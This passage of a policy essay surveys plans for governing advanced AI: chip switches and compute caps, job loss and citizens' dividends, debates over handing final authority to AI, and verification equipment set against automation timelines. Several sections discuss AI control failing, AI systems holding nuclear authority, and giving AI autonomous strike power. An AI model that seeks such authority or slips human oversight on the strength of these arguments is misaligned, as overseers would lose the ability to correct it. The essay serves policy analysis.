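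Chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed along with data centres, because a country that kept its chip factories could soon rebuild, and one that kept its robots could build new factories. Plan A therefore puts both in zones that the rival can easily destroy. Forethought says destroying them would mean losing most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and a president about to destroy most of his country's industry would face far greater pressure.

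The remote switches are the most believable part, because a chip that needs constant permission to run stops when its owner's rival does nothing. No general has to order a strike, but someone must still decide to withhold permission, and factories and robots would need switches too. The threat is probably credible in the first year or two, when little depends on the new data centres. Each year after that, carrying it out would do more harm, while the growing stock of chips would make it more necessary.

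Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a treaty-breaking country's data centres without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy in minutes. It would also violate the one military principle that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen.

### Starting with fewer chips

Forethought leans towards having governments stop the building of chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through software. This resembles Plan A* and has the same main weakness, which is that better algorithms leak to covert projects. As partial remedies, Forethought suggests that companies could favour algorithms that work only at very large scale, and could design hardware and software together so that the best software runs badly on anyone else's chips.

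It would also mean giving up safety benefits, because developers with less compute would turn to neuralese sooner. Forethought calls this "a big deal" and isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

It starts with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments found that they couldn't trust the new software, they could build more data centres, though this would take time. If they started with hardware and then found that they couldn't detect cheating quickly or rely on each other to destroy chips, they would have to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world. This argument is persuasive as long as algorithms don't leak much, because governments can't take back a published algorithm.

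## Who holds power and income while AI takes over work

Most people might lose their income and political influence even if an agreement lasted for decades and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies need them as employees and customers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that citizens whose work was no longer needed would be "just mouths to feed" to a government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could erode people's influence without a sudden takeover. As AI gradually replaces human work and thinking, it weakens the ways people control the economy and the state, such as voting and consumer choice. A strike, for example, has no force if machines do the work.

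Whoever controls the AI systems would gain the power and income that everyone else lost. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could take over all the jobs while choosing their models' values in private. A slight political bias in a popular chatbot could then swing an election without anyone noticing. The AI Futures Project adds that even if a company solved alignment, one person or a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world.

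People who study AI risk increasingly share this concern. Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* describes an assessment by 272 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The experts gave five dangers more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if society handles them well. One of the five is the centralisation of power, and another is inequality and unemployment.

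### Many developers and public values

Plan A's main protection against a private takeover is competition among dozens of companies with similar systems. The companies would also have to publish the values they train into their models, a requirement Kokotajlo compares to ingredient labels on food. Customers who disliked one company's values could switch to an equally good product.

Such a label would be less reliable than one on food, at least at first. A developer can publish what it tried to teach a model, but today's methods can't confirm what the model learned. In Plan A's scenario, developers can write goals directly into a model by 2038, several years after AI has matched the best human experts. Competition isn't certain either. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, gives a probability of about 70% that the plan would lead to many AI systems of roughly equal power.

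Spreading power can also be an excuse for neglecting safety. Platformer criticises a manifesto by Mark Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems. It points out that his company, Meta, has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws. Plan A avoids this mistake by holding all its competing companies to the same capability ceiling.

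### Limits on the spread of automation

In Plan A's story, governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that other countries can monitor. They also limit growth in the number of robots and the amount of compute to fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for each robot costs around $200,000. With these limits, the economy at most about doubles each year.

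The limits are partly meant to stop either rival from pulling far ahead. Alexander calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that if the American economy grew 150% a year and China's 100%, the United States would be nine times bigger after ten years and could easily crush China.

The limits would do much less for workers. If the robot cap quadrupled in 2033, it would allow 320 million robots in a country that now has about 170 million workers. The reviewer also expects a large shock to jobs around 2031 without regulation, so a cap starting in 2032 would come too late. He thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because a limit per person would narrow China's lead in robots and the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had. He suggests leaving robots out of the initial deal and adding a cap a year or two later.

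In a November statement, Amodei suggested a more direct remedy, writing that it may make sense "to slow or even stop some AI deployments" where they would seriously disrupt jobs. That would protect particular workers better than a general cap, but he proposed no rule for choosing which workers to protect.

### The dividend and the growth behind it

In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, compared with nearly half today. Most of the rest live on the citizens' dividend, which the government funds with most of the fees from compute and robot permits. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, which quotes the scenario, instead gives $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

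The permit fees could cover the scenario's starting figure. If the cap had quadrupled over the previous year, 60 million of the 80 million robots in 2032 would be new. At $200,000 each, their permits would raise $12 trillion, or about $45,000 for each of roughly 270 million American adults, not counting any compute fees.

The later figures are harder to interpret. Alexander's dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. He ties the dividend to compute because most other goods become extremely cheap, so $1.6 million is a better guide to how much compute someone could buy than to how much better they would live. Compute growth doesn't fully explain the increase either, since the cap limits it to sixteenfold in two years. The scenario's own rise, about 22-fold in three years, fits within that limit.

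All this depends on the claim that AI systems and robots can do workers' jobs. In standard growth theory, output depends on workers and on capital, such as machines and buildings. A country can build machines much faster than its workforce can grow, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26%. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, factories can produce labour too, and doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Plan A's growth figures rely on this reasoning, and growth would be slower if the economy were held back by something machines can't supply.

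Most economists expect far less growth than Plan A projects, even with very capable AI. In its story, American output grows a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would make the economy about 60 times larger. The reviewer expects 30 to 60% a year. RAND, an American research institute, found that AI that can completely replace workers added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth compared with AI that only assists them, and described its results as an upper bound. The most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper on Anthropic's website, has GDP 32% higher by 2030, and the paper places even this well beyond mainstream estimates.

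A modest dividend could be paid even if growth were much slower. Paying every adult $25,000 would cost nearly $7 trillion, about a fifth of today's American economy and more than the federal government collects in taxes. That would be very hard but not impossible. Paying every adult $1 million would cost $270 trillion, while the whole economy would produce only about $50 trillion in 2035 if RAND's 3.8 percentage points were added to today's growth of about 2%.

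The forecast of lost jobs depends less on growth. AI could take most jobs by being slightly cheaper than people, without making the country much richer. That would be the worst case for the dividend, since people would lose their wages and the government would have little new wealth to share. Harvard economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied the federal budget under several combinations of growth, inequality and job loss, and concluded that policies that work across different scenarios would be especially valuable. A dividend set as a share of AI revenue would do this better than a fixed sum.

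People outside the United States and China would get much less. According to Benzinga, in the scenario the US government would pay about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. The American dividend would be about 37 times as large at first and 100 times as large by 2035.

### OpenAI's proposals and other ways to share the income

OpenAI published its own economic plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. By then, white-collar payrolls had shrunk for 29 months in a row, according to Quartz. The 13-page paper proposes taxes on robots, a public wealth fund that pays citizens dividends, a four-day week, and safety nets that expand automatically. Altman called it a starting point rather than a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

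Plan A funds its dividend from permits, so the government raises the money by limiting robots and compute. OpenAI's fund would earn money when AI companies did well, which would give citizens a stake in the companies' profits but also a reason to oppose limits on those companies. OpenAI also proposes a shorter working week to share out the remaining work. This would help while AI was replacing part of each job, but not once AI could do nearly all jobs.

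OpenAI's plan is also less specific. Mentat's *The robot tax, rebranded* points out that Altman proposed much of it in 2021 with a 2.5% tax rate, which the new paper leaves out. Without a rate, nobody can work out what the fund would pay. Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would amount to a one-time payment of less than $200 per American adult.

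Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law, proposed an AI dividend when he ran for Congress. It would draw on shares in AI companies, a tax on AI use, and changes to the tax rules that now reward companies for investing in AI that reduces work. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez favour a similar charge on AI use because governments could enforce it through the same systems that track compute. The tax would go to the country where people used the AI, even if the data centre was abroad. That would help countries that have no AI companies and would otherwise depend on American generosity.

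Bores thinks a dividend has to come before mass job losses, because afterwards wealth will be too concentrated for politicians to act. His own campaign gives some support for this. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), political committees funded by AI billionaires spent heavily to defeat him.

A dividend would not fully restore the influence people lose when nobody needs their work. Employers have to keep paying wages to get work done, but a government could stop paying a dividend and lose only votes. Shares that citizens owned themselves would be harder to take away than a dividend, though only if courts still protected property.

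### Whether people should hand over final authority

Plan A ends by giving AI systems authority that people cannot take back. After the 2040 handover, AI systems secure the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep running the policy layer. Alexander reasons that once AI is fully aligned, the worst remaining dangers come from people. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI controlling them would refuse.

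The draft essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. In Plan A, people would hand over decisions only in the sovereignty layer, but they would hand over trust in both layers. Human leaders would run policy only as long as the AI systems let them, so the systems' values would matter more than any constitution. Alexander expects each country to choose values for its own AI systems or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The systems would then bargain over any conflicts. Anyone who had secretly influenced those values in the 2030s would still have power after the handover.

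In November 2026, several leading figures in the industry publicly opposed any such handover. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than them in every field. He wanted the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on it. Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch".

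Axios then reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed people should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* adds that the company disputed this. Amodei himself said that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compared the case for it to the old claim that autocrats make better decisions than voters, and said that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that in 2024 he had predicted AI would take the lead and give orders to people as well as to other AI. He was predicting this, not recommending it, but the prediction suggests he expected strong pressure to hand over authority.

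Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also rejected a handover, according to Mowshowitz. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also described how people might stay in charge. They would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that the misaligned ones can't become able to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail at the current pace of progress and would need a cap on that pace, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

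The main reply to all of them is that permanent human control may not be stable. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can. If people only slow the company down, its managers have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel". When every company faces the same pressure, people lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should. Ball is warning against this outcome, but the incentives he describes might produce it despite good intentions.

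Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expects that refusing to hand more and more decisions to AI will become uncompetitive, and that control will eventually stop working. It prefers deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants to hand over most high-stakes decisions, but only to well-tested, aligned systems whose values can change as they reflect. Mowshowitz thinks the alternatives to a handover are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

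This reply is strong against anyone who wants superintelligence, open competition and human control together. It is weaker against a plan that keeps a ceiling on AI capability, because competition can push people aside only if rivals are free to build more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and expect people and organisations to stay in control even without a ceiling, as overseeing AI becomes a larger part of their jobs. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. If they are wrong, human control would depend on how long the ceiling lasted.

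One participant in the online discussion *AI 161 Part 2* imagines a possible middle course, in which a single superintelligence enforces a few firm limits, above all against building others like it, and otherwise leaves people free. This resembles Plan A's two layers, but he doubts it would count as people remaining in control.

Oversight could also fail slowly, because people who only review an AI system's work may lose the skill to judge it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* expects people to advise AI systems after a handover, for instance on what humans value. A reader replied that people learn to judge difficult work by doing it, and that nobody would notice as the skill faded. The leaders who run Plan A's policy layer, or the people Barak wants to keep in charge, could lose the skill in the same way. A society that wanted to be able to refuse a handover would need some people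 to keep doing difficult work themselves, even after AI could do it better.

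## What has to be built first, and what depends on it

Most of these plans assume that someone will control the pace of AI until people either hand authority to it or refuse to. Nobody can do that yet. Most of the necessary parts are still prototypes or drafts, and some cannot work until others do. In the table, a dagger marks a loop, in which two parts each need the other to work first.

| Component | What it needs first | What it makes possible | What fails without it |
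|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Reports from chipmakers, sellers and owners | Inspectors know where to look | Every later check misses the hidden chips |
| Compute disclosures | Company logs, agreed categories, auditors | Caps and waiting periods within one country | Companies can break a rule on unreported chips |
| Monitoring devices | Chip records, hardware for testing, political will † | Rules that allow some training and ban the rest | Rivals can check little except a complete stop |
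| Checkable limit | Records, monitoring, a definition of what it limits | Time for research and law-making | Each side suspects the other of cheating |
| Secure model weights | Better-protected data centres, vetted staff | A lead that a careful developer can afford to spend | Thieves carry on where the careful developer stopped |
| Safety research | Time †, compute, access to current models | Evidence about the next, more capable models | A slowdown only postpones the danger |
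| Government testing staff | Money, access to companies' models † | Judgements that don't rely on the companies | Officials depend on the firms they regulate |
| Deal between rivals | Political will, checks that both sides trust | A limit on both countries | The more careful country risks its lead |
| Political will | Evidence of danger, evidence that checks work † | Laws, money and a deal | The other parts remain pilot projects |
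| Shared income | Something to charge fees on, such as recorded compute | Lasting public support | People lose pay and influence even if AI is safe |

The loop between monitoring and political will is the hardest to break. Politicians are reluctant to propose a deal that nobody can check, and few people will pay for monitoring equipment until a politician has proposed a deal. In its August recommendations, the Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that governments often needed to be able to verify a nuclear arms control agreement before they would enter it. It also says that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for verifying AI agreements.

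IFP proposes starting with something cheap that requires no deal. A consortium of companies, philanthropists and the American government's testing centre would buy hardware for researchers to experiment on, at a cost of perhaps tens of millions of dollars. It would then run a contest in which teams operate small data centres under mock agreements. A team could win prizes by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. If the cheats kept winning, politicians would learn that before they relied on the equipment in a treaty.

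Testing staff and access to companies also depend on each other. Officials need expertise to know what to ask companies for, but they gain much of it from seeing inside the companies. IFP proposes placing government staff in the companies and raising the testing centre's budget to at least $84 million a year, more than five times the $15 million that Lee and Hedlin reported.

Safety research and a slowdown in AI development depend on each other. Researchers need the extra time to produce their best evidence, and governments will probably maintain a slowdown only if the research seems to be making progress. Pilot projects cannot fully resolve this, because results from today's models can show only part of what the extra time would achieve. Governments will therefore have to take the first year or two of any slowdown partly on trust.

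### From chip records to a higher limit

The longest chain in the table begins with chip records, and in November the US government took a step towards better ones. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a rule issued on the 16th requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts as a possible violator. Exporters shipping to five countries through which chips might be diverted also need a licence, unless the buyer is based in the United States, in which case they must report their shipments every month.

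The rule will produce some of the records an agreement would need, but its threshold is nearly 50 times that of MIRI's draft treaty, which requires registration above 16 H100s. The rule also may not be enforced. ChinaTalk reports that a week later, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips and espionage.

Monitoring devices come next because inspectors must first know which buildings to put them in, and even a perfect device in a declared data centre gives no information about undeclared ones.

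With records and monitoring in place, governments could set a limit and check compliance, provided they had defined what the limit covered. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a definition of capabilities research. Restricting the activity should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should persist even when companies relabel their work to avoid the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts. A definition that included everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions but leave no exempt compute for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some work, but would rather restrict a harmless project than miss a dangerous one.

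Even with a good definition, an audit can be wrong. Larsen and Dean say that the basic version of their audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could really be using 21%. At the growth rates used earlier, 2.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, compute would take three to five months to grow by that much, which is a large part of the year the cap is supposed to gain.

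The amount of time a limit provides is also uncertain. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. An explosion that would otherwise take a year could take anywhere from three and a half to eight years. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

Researchers would use that time to produce evidence on whether slightly more capable models would be safe, and whoever controlled the limit could then raise it a step. The new models would need new tests, so these steps would repeat. An early failure would undermine the later steps. For example, if the chip records had missed a large covert project, a convincing safety case for the legal models would be no evidence that the hidden ones were safe.

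These dependencies affect when each part can be finished more than when work on it can start. Researchers can study today's models while engineers build monitoring devices, and lawyers can draft the rules for raising a limit years before anyone applies them.

### Whether the equipment could be ready in time

If serious work on monitoring equipment began in December 2026 and took one to two years, as Alexander estimates, the equipment would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. That leaves a year of slack if the work takes one year and none if it takes two. A domestic compute cap that delayed automation by a year would add a year of slack in either case.

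Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This surprised the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration from AI by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

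The next table shows the slack in months under several forecasts. A minus sign means the equipment arrives after AI research has been automated.

| Forecast | Date | No cap, one-year build | No cap, two-year build | Cap, one-year build | Cap, two-year build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 | −10 | −22 | +2 | −10 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | September 2027 | −3 | −15 | +9 | −3 |
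| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | 0 | −12 | +12 | 0 |
| Trend in reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 | +6 | −6 | +18 | +6 |
| Kokotajlo's view in July | End of 2028 | +12 | 0 | +24 | +12 |
| METR's simple model | About 2032 | +54 | +42 | +66 | +54 |

The first four dates come from Lifland and colleagues. The last comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) and is for a slightly different milestone. The calculation treats "late 2027" as December 2027 and "about 2032" as mid-2032.

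Most of these dates are medians or central estimates, so zero slack means roughly an even chance of being late. The figures with a cap are also optimistic, because they assume that the cap starts in January 2027 and gains a year. Evidence on how much research depends on compute suggests that it might gain less. In the February row, automation would arrive only a month or two after the cap took effect, so the cap could hardly have gained a year by then.

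The forecasts are unstable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. METR criticised an earlier version of the same group's model because changing one parameter could shift that date from 2028 to 2049. A single revision can therefore move a forecast by more time than the cap is expected to gain.

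Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer. This seems the right test, and building monitoring equipment passes only the second part. The equipment would be very useful if automation came in 2029 or later, but would probably arrive too late if automation came next year.

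If the equipment is late, a slowdown would still be possible, but it would be cruder. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Until better tools exist, it warns, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. It wants intelligence agencies to improve their own monitoring of foreign compute in case a deal is reached before those tools are ready.

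A domestic cap depends less on the equipment, because a government can audit its own companies and take them to court. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that audited disclosure should come first. Without it, he argues, a company could use unreported chips to break nearly any restriction short of switching off the chips.

The United States might also be able to keep a cap in place for longer than critics of the cap fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

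### Building the capacity before deciding to use it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, separates whether the world should halt AI development from whether it could, two questions that arguments about a halt often conflate. Its "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting AI development on demand. MIRI's staff expect that the world will need to use it, but they argue that people who don't share their fear of misaligned AI should still want it, because the ability to monitor and restrict frontier AI would also help against terrorism and dangerous rivalry between states.

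The agenda lists about 400 research questions. They include which chips governments would still need to monitor after a halt began, and how companies and governments should respond to an emergency and learn the right lessons from it. A government could fund research on most of these questions without committing itself to anything.

Scher and colleagues similarly offer their draft treaty as an end goal, since they admit that the political will for it does not exist, and they add a staged version that builds up to it from today's situation. The treaty's requirements suggest much of the order, because governments would have to find the existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use before they could enforce the limits on training. The early stages would be useful even to a government that never accepted the last one. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient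 if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective if they wait.

IFP arrives at many of the same preparations from a much less alarmed starting point. It thinks that even "paced" AI research might improve models much faster than today. Its recommendations have to meet five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
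- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
- They do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Several of the 23 recommendations are about verification, including a pilot data centre that outsiders can fully verify and research programmes at two government science agencies. IFP also wants the testing centre to write guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, covering which risks would be unacceptable and how companies would move staff and compute to other work. The guidelines would be voluntary. IFP thinks they would be useful mainly for making officials and companies plan what to do after such a jump.

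IFP cites as a precedent Project Vela, an American research programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. It began in 1959, four years before the two countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement might likewise cover only what governments can check when they negotiate it, which is a good reason to expand what they can check beforehand.

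Preparing to slow AI down without yet deciding whether to do so makes the most sense when there will be time to decide later. If AI research is automated in 2027, a government that spends that year building the capacity to slow down may never get to use it. Lifland therefore wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible. 80,000 Hours wants California to act immediately as a stopgap until Congress does.

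### Preparations that help some plans and harm others

Some preparations are useful whichever plan a government eventually chooses, while others favour one plan at another's expense.

| Preparation | Plans it helps | Plans it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing staff | All | None |
| Defences against hacking and pandemics | All | None |
| Chip register | Domestic cap, Plan A, halt | None directly, though a leaked register would list targets |
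| Monitoring devices | Plan A, halt | None while they are prototypes |
| Secure model weights | Domestic cap, Plan A, national lead | Deterrence by sabotage |
| Open research | Plan A | Halt, national lead |
| More data centres | National lead, Plan A while it holds | Halt, Plan A if it fails |
| Tighter export controls | National lead, domestic cap | A deal with China |

Defences against hacking and pandemics can also reduce the need for a slowdown. IFP argues that a society better able to withstand disruption from AI could let AI become more capable before having to slow its development. One of its proposals is a three-year national effort to use frontier AI to find and fix weaknesses in open-source code.

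The clearest conflict is over data centres. IFP wants Congress to make them easier to build and power, because a larger lead in compute would give the United States more time and a stronger position in negotiations. Someone who expects a deal to collapse would see the same data centres as a danger, because they could speed up an intelligence explosion after the collapse. Larsen estimates that ten times as much research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times faster. Building more data centres is therefore a low-regret policy only for people who think the danger is small or expect the United States to use its lead wisely.

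Export controls involve a similar trade-off. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and is about eight months ahead in capability. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold. In the best case, with measures against distillation as well, the capability lead could grow to more than two years. A two-year lead would give American companies far more room to be careful. But the United Nations brief points out that existing export controls already make compute contentious to verify. China has some reason to see a chip register as another tool for enforcing those controls, and it might be more willing to accept one that its own officials had helped design. IFP proposes that the two countries use their AI dialogue to discuss verification technology, which could help.

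Openness is harder to reverse than most other preparations. A government can stop building data centres or relax an export rule, but it cannot take back published research. It would therefore make sense to start with disclosures that every plan can use, such as how companies divide their compute and what incidents they have had, and to delay publishing training methods until a government has chosen a plan that requires it.

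### Whether prepared powers would be misused

An off switch is also a means of control over companies and other countries. A government could use it against a company it disliked, or to protect a favoured one from competition. MIRI's agenda rates most of the main risks as low under an off switch and halt, but it rates the risk that the world gets stuck with a harmful regime as medium, which is no better than its rating for continuing with light regulation. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the current course opens more.

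A government might also use the switch too early. A frightened president could stop development while AI systems were still too weak to help much with safety research, and the public might have lost patience by the time a stop would achieve more.

IFP replies that if serious harm occurs, voters will demand action whether or not anyone has planned for it, and an unplanned response could be ill-considered or even draconian. Early signs of this include New York's pause on permits for the largest new data centres and the statewide moratoriums that fourteen states are considering. These measures would limit helpful and dangerous uses of AI alike.

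This reply works well for preparations that mainly provide information. A chip register, trained testers and audited accounts of compute would make a panicked decision better informed while giving a government little new power to stop anyone. The reply works less well for the means of stopping AI. 80,000 Hours sees signs that Congress might pass "kill switches" by a veto-proof majority, and those would be much easier to abuse. A law creating one could specify in advance what evidence would justify using it, make each use expire unless Congress renewed it, and let a court review the decision. Legislators are more likely to write such limits now than in the week after a disaster.
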